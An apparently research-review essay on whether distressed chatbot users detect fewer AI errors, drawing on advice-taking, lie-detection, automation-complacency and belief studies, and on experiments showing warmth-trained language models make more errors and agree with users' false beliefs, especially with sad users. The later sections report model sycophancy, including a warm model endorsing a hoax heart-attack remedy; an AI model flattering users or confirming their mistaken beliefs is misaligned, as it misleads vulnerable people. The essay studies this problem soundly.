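*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (Häusser, Leder and colleagues, 2016) compared 46 students kept awake for 24 hours with 50 who had slept normally. When estimating flight distances, the sleepless students moved 43% of the way toward the advice they were given, and the rested students moved 34%. With the weaker adviser, whose estimates were off by 55% on average, the sleepless students moved 34% of the way and the rested students 22%. With the better adviser, the figures were 53% and 47%, a difference that could have been chance. Tiredness isn't an emotion, but it produces a milder version of the pattern that Gino and her co-authors reported for anxiety, and researchers studying people who use chatbots at night could easily mistake one for the other.

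*Anxiety Selectively Increases Information-Seeking in Response to Large Changes* (2022) found that anxious participants sought more information only after a large change in the environment. It measured anxiety as a trait in 42 people and induced it in a second study of 48, using the kind of stress Cingl used. A soothing reply that matches what the parent hoped to hear is not much of a change, so on this evidence her fear may not lead her to check a second source. She might check one if an answer contradicted what the chatbot had told her an hour earlier.

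Only one of these studies of pressure involved advice from an AI. Haduong and Smith asked 302 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with advice from an AI that was wrong half the time. When participants stood to lose 80 cents for each mistake, they spent 40% longer on their first judgment and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. This is weak evidence that the parent's stake in the answer won't protect her, because people are close to guessing when they judge fake reviews, and extra care may not have been able to help much.

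With a 30-second limit, participants took only about 20 seconds on average, and one wrote that they "just went with" the AI's decision. Haduong and Smith attribute this partly to anxiety about the time limit, but they did not measure anxiety, and rushing alone could explain the result. Their AI was a simple text classifier, with explanations from ChatGPT in one condition, so the study also differs somewhat from a conversation with a current chatbot.

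These studies make it fairly likely that anxious people accept more advice when they are unsure of their own judgment. It is much less certain that anxiety makes them worse at telling wrong answers from right ones, because almost all the evidence for this comes from the 2012 paper.

### Sadness and careful reading

Feelings-as-information theory instead predicts that a mildly sad user should be better at checking AI output than a user in a good mood. People take a low mood as a sign that something is wrong and attend to details, whereas in a good mood they assume all is well and rely on habits and first impressions.

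In *On The Role of Affect in Interpersonal Trust*, Forgas distinguishes two ways a low mood could affect trust. It brings negative thoughts to mind, which make everything look a little less trustworthy. This should lower a person's criterion for objecting, so that she objects to more answers, right and wrong alike. A low mood also encourages slower and more detailed processing, which should raise her sensitivity, meaning her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A company would want the second effect far more than the first, and many experiments on mood and trust do not separate them.

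In one experiment that Forgas describes, participants received good or bad feedback on a task and then judged whether actors' facial expressions were genuine. Those in a bad mood trusted the expressions less, whether the expressions were positive, neutral or negative. This looks like a pure shift in criterion, since nothing in the result suggests that they had become better at judging faces.

Lie detection gives a better test because the researchers know who is lying. *On being happy and gullible* (Forgas and East, 2008) found that a negative mood made people more sceptical and better at detecting deception, while a positive mood had the opposite effect. *The influence of affective states on the process of lie detection* (Reinhard and Schwarz, 2012) proposed that sadness helps by turning people's attention to what the speaker is saying. Most people look for lies in nonverbal cues such as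 averted eyes, which are poor guides, and they do better when they concentrate on the content.

Park and Daibo (2014), in *Effects of Anger and Sadness on Detecting Deception*, compared how well sad, angry and neutral participants detected lies. Forty-seven Japanese students spent ten minutes writing about a sad event, an infuriating one or their morning routine. They then watched four short interviews, two honest and two deceptive, with students who had seen a film of a shop theft. The sad group judged 65.6% of the interviews correctly, the neutral group 46.8% and the angry group 38.3%. Sad participants also reported relying more on the speakers' words than angry ones did.

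The effect of mood was about the same for honest and deceptive interviews. This suggests a change in sensitivity, since people who had just become more suspicious would have done better on the lies and worse on the truths. But each person judged only four interviews. The sad group got an average of 2.6 right and the neutral group 1.9, a difference that fell just short of significance. Only the difference between the sad and angry groups was clear.

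This finding may not fully apply to a sad person reading a chatbot's answer. Liars' stories tend to be vague or inconsistent, which a careful listener can notice, but a chatbot's wrong answer can be as detailed and coherent as a right one. Someone who asks how long she has to register her father's death can't tell from the wording alone that the deadline she is given is wrong. Closer reading would help her most with errors visible in the text, such as a total that doesn't add up or advice that contradicts an earlier paragraph.

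The strength of the feeling also matters. Forgas studies mild, everyday moods and distinguishes them from more intense emotions, and Park and Daibo note that strong depression or anxiety may disrupt thinking instead of sharpening it. The grief of someone who has just lost her father is far stronger than the moods studied in these experiments.

Depression is a separate condition, and the little evidence about it does not suggest that depressed people are more sceptical of advice. Leon, Weidemann and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive and Emotional Factors Influencing the Incorporation of Advice Into Decision Making*, found no overall link between depressive symptoms and advice-taking among 156 adults. People with more symptoms took more advice if they had recently tried to change or accept their emotions. They also tended to rate the advice as more accurate. All the advice was within 5% of the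 truth, so their higher ratings were justified, but the study cannot show how they would have handled bad advice. The paper also cites earlier work in which young adults with clinical depression took more advice than others.

Some psychologists doubt that any mood has a fixed style of thinking. Park and Daibo describe a rival hypothesis from Hunsinger, Isbell and Clore that a good mood encourages whatever way of thinking is already dominant and a bad mood discourages it. Sadness would then make a trusting reader more careful and a careful reader less so. Most people probably read a chatbot's answers fairly trustingly, in which case both theories predict that sadness would help them catch errors. The predictions would differ for somebody whose job is to check the answers, or for participants in an experiment who have just been told to look for mistakes.

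### Anger, gratitude and trust in one's own view

Sadness and anger both feel bad, but each comes with its own typical appraisal of the situation. The appraisal-tendency framework, which the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner developed, holds that these appraisals carry over into later judgments about other things. Fear involves uncertainty and a lack of control, so a fearful person expects more risks. An angry person feels certain and in control, which makes her more optimistic about risks and, by extension, surer of her own opinion.

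An angry user should therefore take less advice. Gino and her co-authors reported this effect in Experiment 2, where participants who had watched a man being treated unfairly gave advice less weight than the neutral group did and had more confidence in their own estimates. Häusser and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that anger lowers advice-taking and gratitude raises it, but it comes from a 2008 paper by Gino and Schweitzer, so it is not independent support.

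Angry people may reject more advice without getting better at detecting errors, because anger seems to encourage quick judgments. Park and Daibo describe an older experiment in which angry participants were more likely to find a suspect guilty when he fitted a stereotype, while sad participants were not. In their own study, the angry group did worst at spotting lies, though not significantly worse than the neutral group.

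The effect of anger on her objections probably depends on whether the chatbot agrees with her. In the advice experiments, the advice usually differed from the participant's first estimate, so participants who were confident in themselves had reason to resist it. The worker with the tense email may well get an answer that agrees with her. If she is sure her colleague has broken company policy and the chatbot wrongly confirms it, her certainty gives her a reason to accept the error. If it correctly tells her that no rule forbids what he did, she may dispute a right answer. Anger would then lower her criterion for objecting to unwelcome answers and raise it for welcome ones, and a sycophantic chatbot would mostly give her welcome ones. None of the experiments tested this, but it seems more realistic than a general drop in trust.

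A kind reply to an upset person may well make them grateful. A grateful user would be expected to take more advice and object less, the opposite of an angry one. In *Age, anger, and gratitude*, Leon, Weidemann and Bailey (2026) tried to test both emotions by asking 132 adults of different ages to recall an experience that had made them angry or grateful, or a neutral one. The recall task failed to produce the intended emotions, a problem that any future experiment has to plan for. The researchers looked instead at people's overall positive mood and found that it did not correlate with advice-taking. The study therefore neither supports nor contradicts the earlier claims about anger and gratitude, which still lack an independent test.

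### How far to trust small mood experiments

Most of the experiments above had between 40 and 190 participants, divided into two or more groups. With two groups of 16, the size of Park and Daibo's sad and neutral groups, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one standard deviation, which is very large for a psychological effect. With two groups of 50, they have the same chance of detecting a difference of a little over half a standard deviation. When the true effect is smaller, small studies will usually miss it, and the few that find it, which journals are more likely to publish, will overestimate it.

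Larger studies have started to test the underlying theories, with mixed results. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated three of Lerner and Keltner's original studies with 780 Americans. Their paper was a registered report, which means a journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data. The predictions of the appraisal-tendency framework held for people's optimism about risks in general, and for positive and ambiguous events. They failed for negative events and for preferences between risky options. They also failed for hope, an emotion the researchers added.

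The failure for negative events is a problem here because judging whether a baby's fever is dangerous means judging a negative event. Lu and colleagues also measured how prone people are to each emotion and did not try to make anyone angry or afraid. Their partial success therefore supports a link between temperament and judgment, but is weaker evidence of what a passing emotion does.

The most direct evidence on passing emotions comes from *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026), which used film clips to make people feel calm, happy, afraid, sad, or a mixture of sad, angry and disgusted, and then had them take risks with real money. It had 7,000 participants and a detailed analysis plan fixed in advance. Small experiments had suggested that emotions would change how much risk people took, but none did in this study, even though the clips had large effects on the emotions they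 targeted.

Emotions could still affect error detection, because deciding whether to take a gamble is different from deciding whether somebody else knows better. The second decision depends more on a person's confidence in her own knowledge. But a film clip can frighten people without changing their decisions, so evidence that participants felt anxious is not evidence that they judged any worse. Anyone planning a study of chatbot users should expect much smaller effects than those in the 2012 anxiety paper, and should treat even their direction as a hypothesis.

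Real effects might also be larger than the big null result suggests. A participant who watches a sad clip knows it is only a clip, and the feeling fades within minutes. The parent's fear lasts all night and concerns the question she is asking. Incidental emotion is cleaner to study, but it may be a weak version of what users feel when they turn to a chatbot.

### Predictions for each emotion

The predictions in the table compare a person who feels each emotion with a calm one. All are inferences from research on other tasks.

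| Emotion | Predicted change in sensitivity (d') | Predicted change in criterion (c) | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Lower | Higher | Weak to moderate for the criterion: the 2015 benevolence study supports it, but Cingl found no effect of stress. Weak for sensitivity: the main source is Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, whose co-authors cannot reproduce the results |
| Mild sadness | Higher, mainly for errors that careful reading can reveal | Lower | Weak to moderate: several lie-detection studies agree, but the samples can be very small and lies differ from chatbot errors |
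| Severe sadness or depression | Unclear, possibly lower | Unclear, possibly higher | Very weak: Leon and colleagues' 2024 study found no overall link with advice-taking and did not test bad advice |
| Anger | Lower | Lower for unwelcome answers, possibly higher for welcome ones | Weak: the advice-taking results come from Gino's papers, and the split between welcome and unwelcome answers is untested |
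| Gratitude | No clear prediction | Higher | Very weak: one earlier finding by Gino and Schweitzer, and a 2026 test whose emotion induction failed |

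## How often calm or busy users miss automated errors

Calm people miss plenty of errors too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overrode only about 40% of an AI's wrong advice, even though no one had tried to upset them. If a company finds that its distressed users accept half of a chatbot's wrong answers, it can't blame distress until it knows how many the same users accept when they aren't distressed.

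Researchers have directly studied how often calm or busy people miss errors, by giving them faulty machines or false statements and recording what they do. Extending the results to distressed users is an inference that depends on whether distress works like the conditions psychologists have tested, mainly busyness, distraction and habit.

### Complacency and bias

The classic evidence comes from aviation research. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran two experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

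Some people monitored an automated routine that caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, while others monitored one whose share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the changing one. But when monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

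The main comparison was between constant and changing reliability, and some of the constant routines were consistently unreliable, so the result doesn't show that people stop checking machines because they work well. Perhaps changes in reliability kept giving people reasons to check again. A chatbot's accuracy also changes, but from topic to topic, and its wrong answers look much like its right ones. Someone who mostly asks easy questions may see what looks like constant performance until she asks a harder one, such as a question about a fever.

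Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research that followed. They found that automation complacency, or reduced checking of a system that is usually right, occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. They also reviewed automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own judgment, which leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as the parent does if she reads 39°C and goes back to bed. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. If the chatbot gives the parent the right temperature but leaves out trouble breathing, she might not think to check for it.

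Oversight that relies on users has particular trouble with omissions. Every sentence on the screen may be true, so the parent has nothing to dispute and no reason to press the thumbs-down button.

Complacency occurs only when people have competing tasks, so it is an effect of mental load. Attentional control theory predicts that anxiety has a similar effect, but the flight simulation did not test this. The simulation also differs from a chat. Its operators missed malfunctions in a system they were only partly watching, whereas chatbot users normally read the answer and are more likely to go wrong by believing it.

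### Believing while distracted

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, proposed, following the philosopher Spinoza, that people believe a statement in the act of understanding it. Rejecting a false statement would then take an extra, effortful step, and a person distracted before that step would go on believing it. Descartes held that people first understand a statement and then accept or reject it. If he was right, distraction should interfere equally with accepting and rejecting.

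To test this, the researchers told 35 students they would be learning Hopi words. A computer showed statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", each with a made-up "Hopi" word, usually followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after "true" or "false" appeared, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. Later they answered questions about the statements.

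| Student's later answer | No interruption | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly called a false statement false | 55% | 35% |
| Called a false statement true | 21% | 33% |
| Correctly called a true statement true | 55% | 58% |
| Called a true statement false | 22% | 17% |

(The rows for each kind of statement do not add up to 100% because students could also answer that they had never seen the statement or never learned whether it was true.)

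Interruption made students worse at identifying the false statements but not the true ones, as Spinoza's account predicts. Gilbert and colleagues also considered whether interrupted students had guessed "true" when unsure. The test included some statements the students had never seen, and they mistakenly called these false more often than true (8% versus 3%).

If calling a false statement false counts as a hit and calling a true one false counts as a false alarm, the interruption lowered sensitivity (d') from roughly 0.90 to 0.57 and raised the criterion (c) from roughly 0.32 to 0.67. The students became worse at telling true statements from false ones and less ready to call anything false. These figures are shaky because each student saw only two false statements with an interruption, for about 70 answers in all.

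In a later experiment by Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, described by Marsh and Yang (2017), participants read crime reports with true statements in black and false ones in red, then recommended prison terms. Half of them did a second task while reading. In one report, the false statements made the crime worse, for example by saying the robber had a gun, and distracted readers recommended longer terms, as if the statements were true. According to an essay on the rationality website Read the Sequences, the false statements slightly affected undistracted readers too. They recommended an average of 7.03 years when the statements made the crime worse and 6.03 when the statements excused it.

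The main objection to this work is that it used made-up facts. Nobody knows anything about twyrins, so the students could not have rejected the statement on their own. Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann point out in *You don't have to believe* that most of the evidence for Gilbert's theory relied on such facts. In four experiments, they tested the rival view that background knowledge lets people check a statement quickly and with little effort as they read it.

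*The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions* (Vorms, Harris and Hahn, 2019) repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. When the statements were plausible, people mistook false ones for true more often than the reverse. When they were implausible, people more often mistook true ones for false. This suggests that people lean toward whatever already seems likely, rather than toward belief in general. If the chatbot had told the parent that urgent care starts at 45°C, she would probably have rejected the number however tired she was. A threshold of 39°C sounds reasonable, so she has less reason to doubt it.

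*Processing of veracity cues* (2025) found part of Gilbert's pattern even when the material formed a coherent story. People remembered information labelled true better than information labelled false, and they more often mistook information labelled false for true than the reverse.

A bigger obstacle to applying these experiments to chatbots is that the researchers told participants which statements were false, so participants only had to remember this. The parent has to work out for herself that 39°C is wrong. The experiments are therefore more informative about what happens after somebody corrects the chatbot, such as a partner who says the number sounds too high. In an experiment in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020), correcting an unfamiliar false claim reduced belief in it when people read with full attention. People who had a second task while reading believed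 the claim about as much as people who had never seen the correction.

*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (2026) applies Gilbert's theory to people who look up health information. It argues that mental load, stress or time pressure can cut off the checking stage and leave readers with their first, automatic acceptance. This is a reasonable hypothesis about distress, but Gilbert's experiment didn't test it, because the tone that interrupted his students was not frightening.

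### Wrong answers from a chatbot

Newer studies test people with language models that make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on people who use AI for tasks such as choosing a car or finding medical information. It distinguishes skepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A skeptical person can be too busy to check, or can miss the error even after checking.

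All 18 studies in the review's summary table examine reliance, six examine verification, and only two examine skepticism, the closest of the three to error detection. Only one study, a quiz in which researchers varied the chatbot's politeness, reports sensitivity and response bias. According to the review, no study compared a high-risk subject such as medicine with a lower-risk one in the same design, so it remains unknown whether people are more suspicious of an answer about a baby's fever than of one about a hotel booking.

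In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions, each with four options and a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. To check an answer, participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button for a web search or open any other site, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. They earned an extra ten pence for each correct answer.

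The questions were obscure, and the wrong answers were believable. One question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress that lived in Nepal and northern India in the late 19th century, but the wrong version of the chatbot's answer was a mosquito.

Eighty-two people consulted a source other than an AI on every question, 63 never did, and 54 did so on only some questions. In written comments, though, 115 people said they checked only under certain conditions. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because people could also check with another AI, but they suggest that more people think of themselves as selective checkers than behave that way.

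People were no more likely to open a non-AI source when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They opened one more often when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, and much less often if they trusted chatbots in general, so a company that counted its users' checks would mostly learn which users are cautious.

Visiting more non-AI pages was not associated with more correct answers either. People who tended to consult other AI tools did better overall, but no better on questions where they consulted them more than usual. This suggests that the extra visits did not help, and that people who use several AI tools did better for other reasons. The study may also understate how much web searches help, because Yazan and colleagues wrote most of the questions themselves and looked for ones where sources conflict. A search for the fever threshold would probably settle that question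 quickly.

When the chatbot was wrong, people who felt familiar with the topic were less likely to find the right answer, while people who were confident in their final answer were more likely to. Remembering a leaflet only well enough for 39°C to feel familiar could therefore do harm.

The participants were probably more careful than most users. Many people gave up on the survey when they learned they had to install the extension. Yazan and colleagues also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. This is a sensible way to remove people who were only clicking through for the money, but it could also remove the most trusting users, who are the most likely to miss errors.

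### A warm tone and the same facts

The study also varied the chatbot's manner. Some participants used a neutral chatbot, and others used a warm one that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to keep exploring the topic. Models trained to be warm may make more errors, but that could not affect these prepared answers, because the warm chatbot had rewritten the neutral answers without changing their content.

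Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with wrong answers (a rise of 0.72 in log-odds, p = .030), where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The estimate is imprecise, as the data are compatible with anything from an 8% increase in the odds to a nearly fourfold one. On the same questions, warmth had no significant effect on whether people chose the right answer (−0.29, p = .347).

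The two results are compatible because, with four options, people can reject the chatbot's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. Suppose 100 people see a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot, and 35 accept it, 35 choose the right option and 30 choose another wrong one. With the warm chatbot, perhaps 50 accept it, 32 choose the right option and 18 choose another wrong one. Agreement rises by 15 people, but most of them would have been wrong anyway. The accuracy result is also too imprecise to rule out real harm, since it is compatible with the odds of being right falling by more than half.

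For the parent, agreement matters more, since she can call the doctor without knowing the right number.

Yazan and colleagues stress that warmth significantly affected agreement only when the chatbot was wrong. But the estimated effect when it was right was almost as large, at 0.66, and just short of significance (p = .057), so the study gives little reason to think that warmth makes people especially likely to accept errors. The following figures are rough calculations from the study's statistical models for an otherwise typical participant. Choosing a different option from the chatbot's counts as rejecting its answer.

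| Chatbot | Rejects wrong answers | Rejects right answers | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 65% | 25% | 1.06 | 0.15 |
| Warm | 47% | 15% | 0.98 | 0.57 |

Sensitivity hardly changes, but the criterion rises a lot. People given the warm chatbot therefore resemble distressed group A in the earlier invented example, and an easier way to object might help them too. But the percentages have wide margins of error, and the study was not designed to measure d' or c.

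These results don't show how distress affects users, because the researchers varied the chatbot's tone, not the users' mood. In real use, distress and a gentle tone often occur together, since a chatbot is likely to be gentler with someone who says she is frightened. If conversation logs showed that frightened people object less, the cause could be their fear, the chatbot's tone or both. An experiment can isolate the effect of fear by giving calm and frightened people the same answers in the same tone.

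### Habit and earlier mistakes

People who use chatbots constantly may check them less. In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) studied "learned dependency", their term for a habit of relying on AI to solve problems. In two experiments, 338 students and then 563 online workers read hospital discharge instructions next to a version by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Some saw an accurate version, while others saw one with medical details altered in three places for the students and six for the workers. Everyone then rated their trust on a five-point scale.

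People trusted accurate versions more, but the difference was smaller among those who reported more dependency. Online workers with average dependency trusted the accurate version about 0.2 points more than the altered one. Each additional point of dependency reduced this gap by 0.46, so it would close less than half a point above average. Above that, the statistical model predicts more trust in the altered version, but this may only result from fitting a straight line to the data, since it is hard to see why anyone would prefer the wrong instructions.

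The trust scale makes the result harder to interpret. In the second experiment, two of its four items were about AI tools in general ("I trust AI tools" and "AI tools are trustworthy"), so a heavy user could agree with them regardless of what she had just read. She might also start so near the top of the scale that an accurate text could barely raise her score.

The trial still gives reason to doubt that users will compare an AI's output with the evidence just because it is in front of them. The original instructions were on the same screen, and in the second experiment some participants saw all six altered passages in bold, which made no detectable difference to their trust. But the researchers didn't ask anyone to find the alterations, so we don't know how many people noticed them. They also randomly assigned only the accuracy and the bold type, and measured dependency with a questionnaire,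 so dependency may dull people's judgment, or people who trust AI easily may come to depend on it.

Ahmed and colleagues note that their simplified task left out influences such as fear, urgency and stress. Researchers could easily mistake habit for one of these. A person who has talked to a chatbot every night through a divorce is probably both upset and used to relying on it, so a comparison with occasional users would mix the effects of distress and habit.

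Seeing a system fail makes people more cautious. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five went wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the tool had failed at easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference.

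The bids after one error and after five differed by only six cents. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate participants had just seen, a chance to use it would be worth 45 cents after one error and 25 after five, a difference of 20 cents. Most participants bid as if the tool were less reliable than it had just been, which is closer to underreliance than to complacency, but they had to write their own instructions for it and may have doubted themselves as much as the AI.

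These participants knew about every error because the study showed them a summary. Chatbot users learn only from the errors they catch. A parent who goes to bed reassured by the 39°C figure, and whose baby is fine in the morning, will remember the chatbot as helpful. If distress does make users miss errors, it may also keep them from learning to be more careful.

### How much worse distress could make it

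The figures from Yazan and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much further distress could reduce error detection. With the neutral chatbot, a typical participant rejected about 65 of every 100 wrong answers. If distress halved her sensitivity and she still rejected 25% of right answers, she would reject only 44 wrong ones. With the warm chatbot, halving sensitivity would lower the number from 47 to 29. So on questions like these, a large effect of distress could do serious damage, and a warm tone would make it worse.

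Halving sensitivity is an arbitrary assumption and probably too pessimistic, because emotion changed people's behaviour little in the 7,000-person study of financial risk. If distress reduced sensitivity by a tenth, the typical participant would still reject about 61 wrong answers with the neutral chatbot, down from 65. A small experiment could easily miss that drop, which is smaller than the one the warm tone seems to cause.

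How much distress can reduce error detection also depends on the task. People whose accuracy is close to chance when calm, like those who judged hotel reviews in Haduong and Smith's experiment, can't get much worse. Distress also can't reduce checking among people who never open a second source. Habitual checkers have the most to lose if being upset makes them skip the search. Skipping it would matter little on a question where the web is as confusing as the chatbot, but it would matter much more for a fever threshold that any reliable medical site would give them.

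The right comparison for the parent is someone equally busy. She is afraid, but she is also holding a crying baby. Judging by the flight simulation, a calm parent holding a crying baby would probably also miss more errors than someone with nothing else to do. If researchers compared her with a relaxed volunteer at a desk, they would attribute to fear errors that came from being busy.

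## Checking whether the model errs more when the user is distressed

Suppose a user catches half of a chatbot's wrong answers, whether she is calm or frightened. If the chatbot gets one question in ten wrong when she sounds calm and two in ten when she sounds frightened, she will miss twice as many errors when she is frightened, even though she is no worse at catching them.

The kind of error also matters. A model that defers to upset users will tend to confirm what they already believe. Like the worker who is sure her colleague has broken company policy, these users will have little reason to object.

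Researchers have tested models by asking them the same question with and without an emotional statement. No real users took part, so these tests measure how often models make errors, but not how many of those errors a distressed person would notice.

### Training models to sound warmer

The best-known study is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher published in *Nature* in April 2026. They took 1,617 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations and used GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style with the same content. They then fine-tuned five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o), training them further on the rewritten replies until they picked up the style.

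The original and warm versions of each model then answered questions from four sets:

- TriviaQA: 500 general-knowledge questions.
- TruthfulQA: 500 questions that invite common misconceptions.
- MedQA: 500 medical exam questions, reworded to sound like someone asking about a relative.
- Disinfo: 125 prompts that test whether a model will promote conspiracy theories.

The researchers also added first-person statements to the questions. Some expressed sadness, anger or happiness, while others described the user's relationship with the model or how much was at stake. In half of the conditions the user also stated a wrong belief, for example that the capital of France is London. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers compared a sample of its grades with human grades.

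On unmodified questions, the warm models made more errors in all four question sets. The increase was 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. After statistical adjustment for the question set and the model tested, the average increase was 7.43 points. In one example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), a warm model's answer about coughing to stop a heart attack included the phrase "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief", whereas most models describe the idea as a hoax.

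When the user expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. With anger or happiness it did not differ significantly from 7.43, and when the user expressed admiration or deference toward the model it narrowed to 5.24. With both an emotional statement and a false belief, warm models made 12.1 points more errors than the originals, compared with a plain average of 6.8 points on unaltered questions. (The paper's abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, but gaps that large occurred only for some models under some conditions.)

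### The gap between models and the effect of sadness

It would be easy to read the 11.9 points as the effect of sadness, but the figure compares a warm model with its original when both have read the same sad statement. To find the effect of sadness, one has to compare a model's answers to sad messages with the same model's answers to plain ones. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), lists each model's accuracy under every condition. Averaging across the five models gives these error rates:

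| Message | Original models | Warm models | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 18.7% | 25.4% | 6.8 |
| With sadness | 19.3% | 30.6% | 11.3 |
| With a false belief | 23.5% | 32.1% | 8.6 |
| With both | 24.2% | 38.9% | 14.7 |

(The 14.7 is higher than the published 12.1 because the published figure also covers anger and happiness.)

When users were sad, error rates rose by only 0.6 percentage points in the original models and by 5.2 points in the warm models. Among the warm models, the rate rose by about 12 points for Llama-8b and Qwen-32b and by 6.6 points for Llama-70b, but it fell slightly for GPT-4o and by 4.6 points for Mistral-Small. The study therefore shows that some models become much less reliable with sad users after being trained to be warm, but it gives no reason to think that chatbots in general get more facts wrong when users are sad.

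Models' errors increased more when users stated a false belief than when they expressed sadness. Stating a false belief raised the original models' error rate by 4.9 points. This matters for distressed users because people who are upset about something have often already formed a view of it.

The parent is frightened rather than sad, and the study didn't test fear. It did test statements that the stakes were high, which fit her situation. These raised the original models' errors by 2.7 points on average, more than four times as much as sadness did. Some of that increase may be chance, but errors rose in all five models.

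### Whether warmth is to blame

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to the intended style. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the model and condition, the cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the error gap from 7.43 to 6.99 points. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and maths, apart from Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

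Simply instructing models to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects. When the message contained a false belief, the instruction lowered Qwen-32b's accuracy by up to 14 points and Llama-70b's by up to 12. But in the 2025 version's figures, Llama-70b was 4.4 points more accurate on plain questions when told to be warm.

The main evidence against the trade-off comes from Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that separating the effect of warmth from that of fine-tuning requires a comparison model trained on the same conversations with the tone unchanged. They fine-tuned three small models this way on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, and these models also got worse. Llama-3.1-8B lost 14 points on a maths test and 9 on TruthfulQA. On TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, the warm versions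 scored between 4 points lower and 9 points higher than the versions with the tone unchanged. They attribute much of the damage to a mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short test questions.

Both sets of results could be right. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues worked with models of about 8 billion parameters and trained them on nearly ten times as many conversations, so those models may have forgotten more. The Oxford researchers ran their cold control on the three larger models but not on Llama-8b, the one most like those in the later study. A cold style may itself improve answers, as it seems to have done for Llama-70b, which would exaggerate the difference between warm and cold versions. Warmth training probably harms larger models somewhat, since their warm versions also did worse than the untouched originals. But we won't know how much of that harm comes from the tone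 until somebody fine-tunes a large model on the same conversations with the tone unchanged.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues also tried matching the tone to the task, with warm replies for emotional support and firm ones where users were likely to want agreement. With this approach, Llama avoided siding with the user on 9.6% of sycophancy test questions, up from 3.7%. This was a large relative improvement, but the model still sided with the user on over 90% of the questions.

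### Emotional prompts and ordinary models

Emotional wording seems to have little effect on the factual accuracy of models that haven't been specially tuned for an experiment, which are the models most people use. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short sentence expressing fear, sadness, anger or another emotion before questions from six test sets. Accuracy on medical questions barely changed, and "extremely afraid" had little more effect than "afraid". Results varied most on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (2026) likewise found accuracy changes of less than 2% for every category of emotional prompt.

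On school maths problems, adding a fearful sentence before the question changed the accuracy of four models by at most 1.3 points. When Zhao and colleagues also paraphrased the question, accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points. This matters because a frightened person's question is less tidy than an exam question. She may ramble or leave out something important. The fever threshold depends on the baby's age, so a parent who forgets to mention that the baby is ten weeks old could get an answer that is right for a toddler. Tests that keep the facts identical can't detect this kind of error, which could easily be more common than errors caused by the emotion itself.

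Shi, Mehreen and colleagues found larger effects on small models using EmoFact, a test that adds sad, angry, happy or desperate statements to 1,664 questions. On medical reasoning questions that required a written answer, accuracy fell from 43% to 29% for the untuned Llama and from 51% to 45% for an untuned DeepSeek model. On multiple-choice medical questions, Llama improved by 4 points and DeepSeek lost 3. Emotional statements also made both models somewhat less likely to contradict their own beliefs under pressure, though one would expect the opposite if distress simply made models more eager to please.

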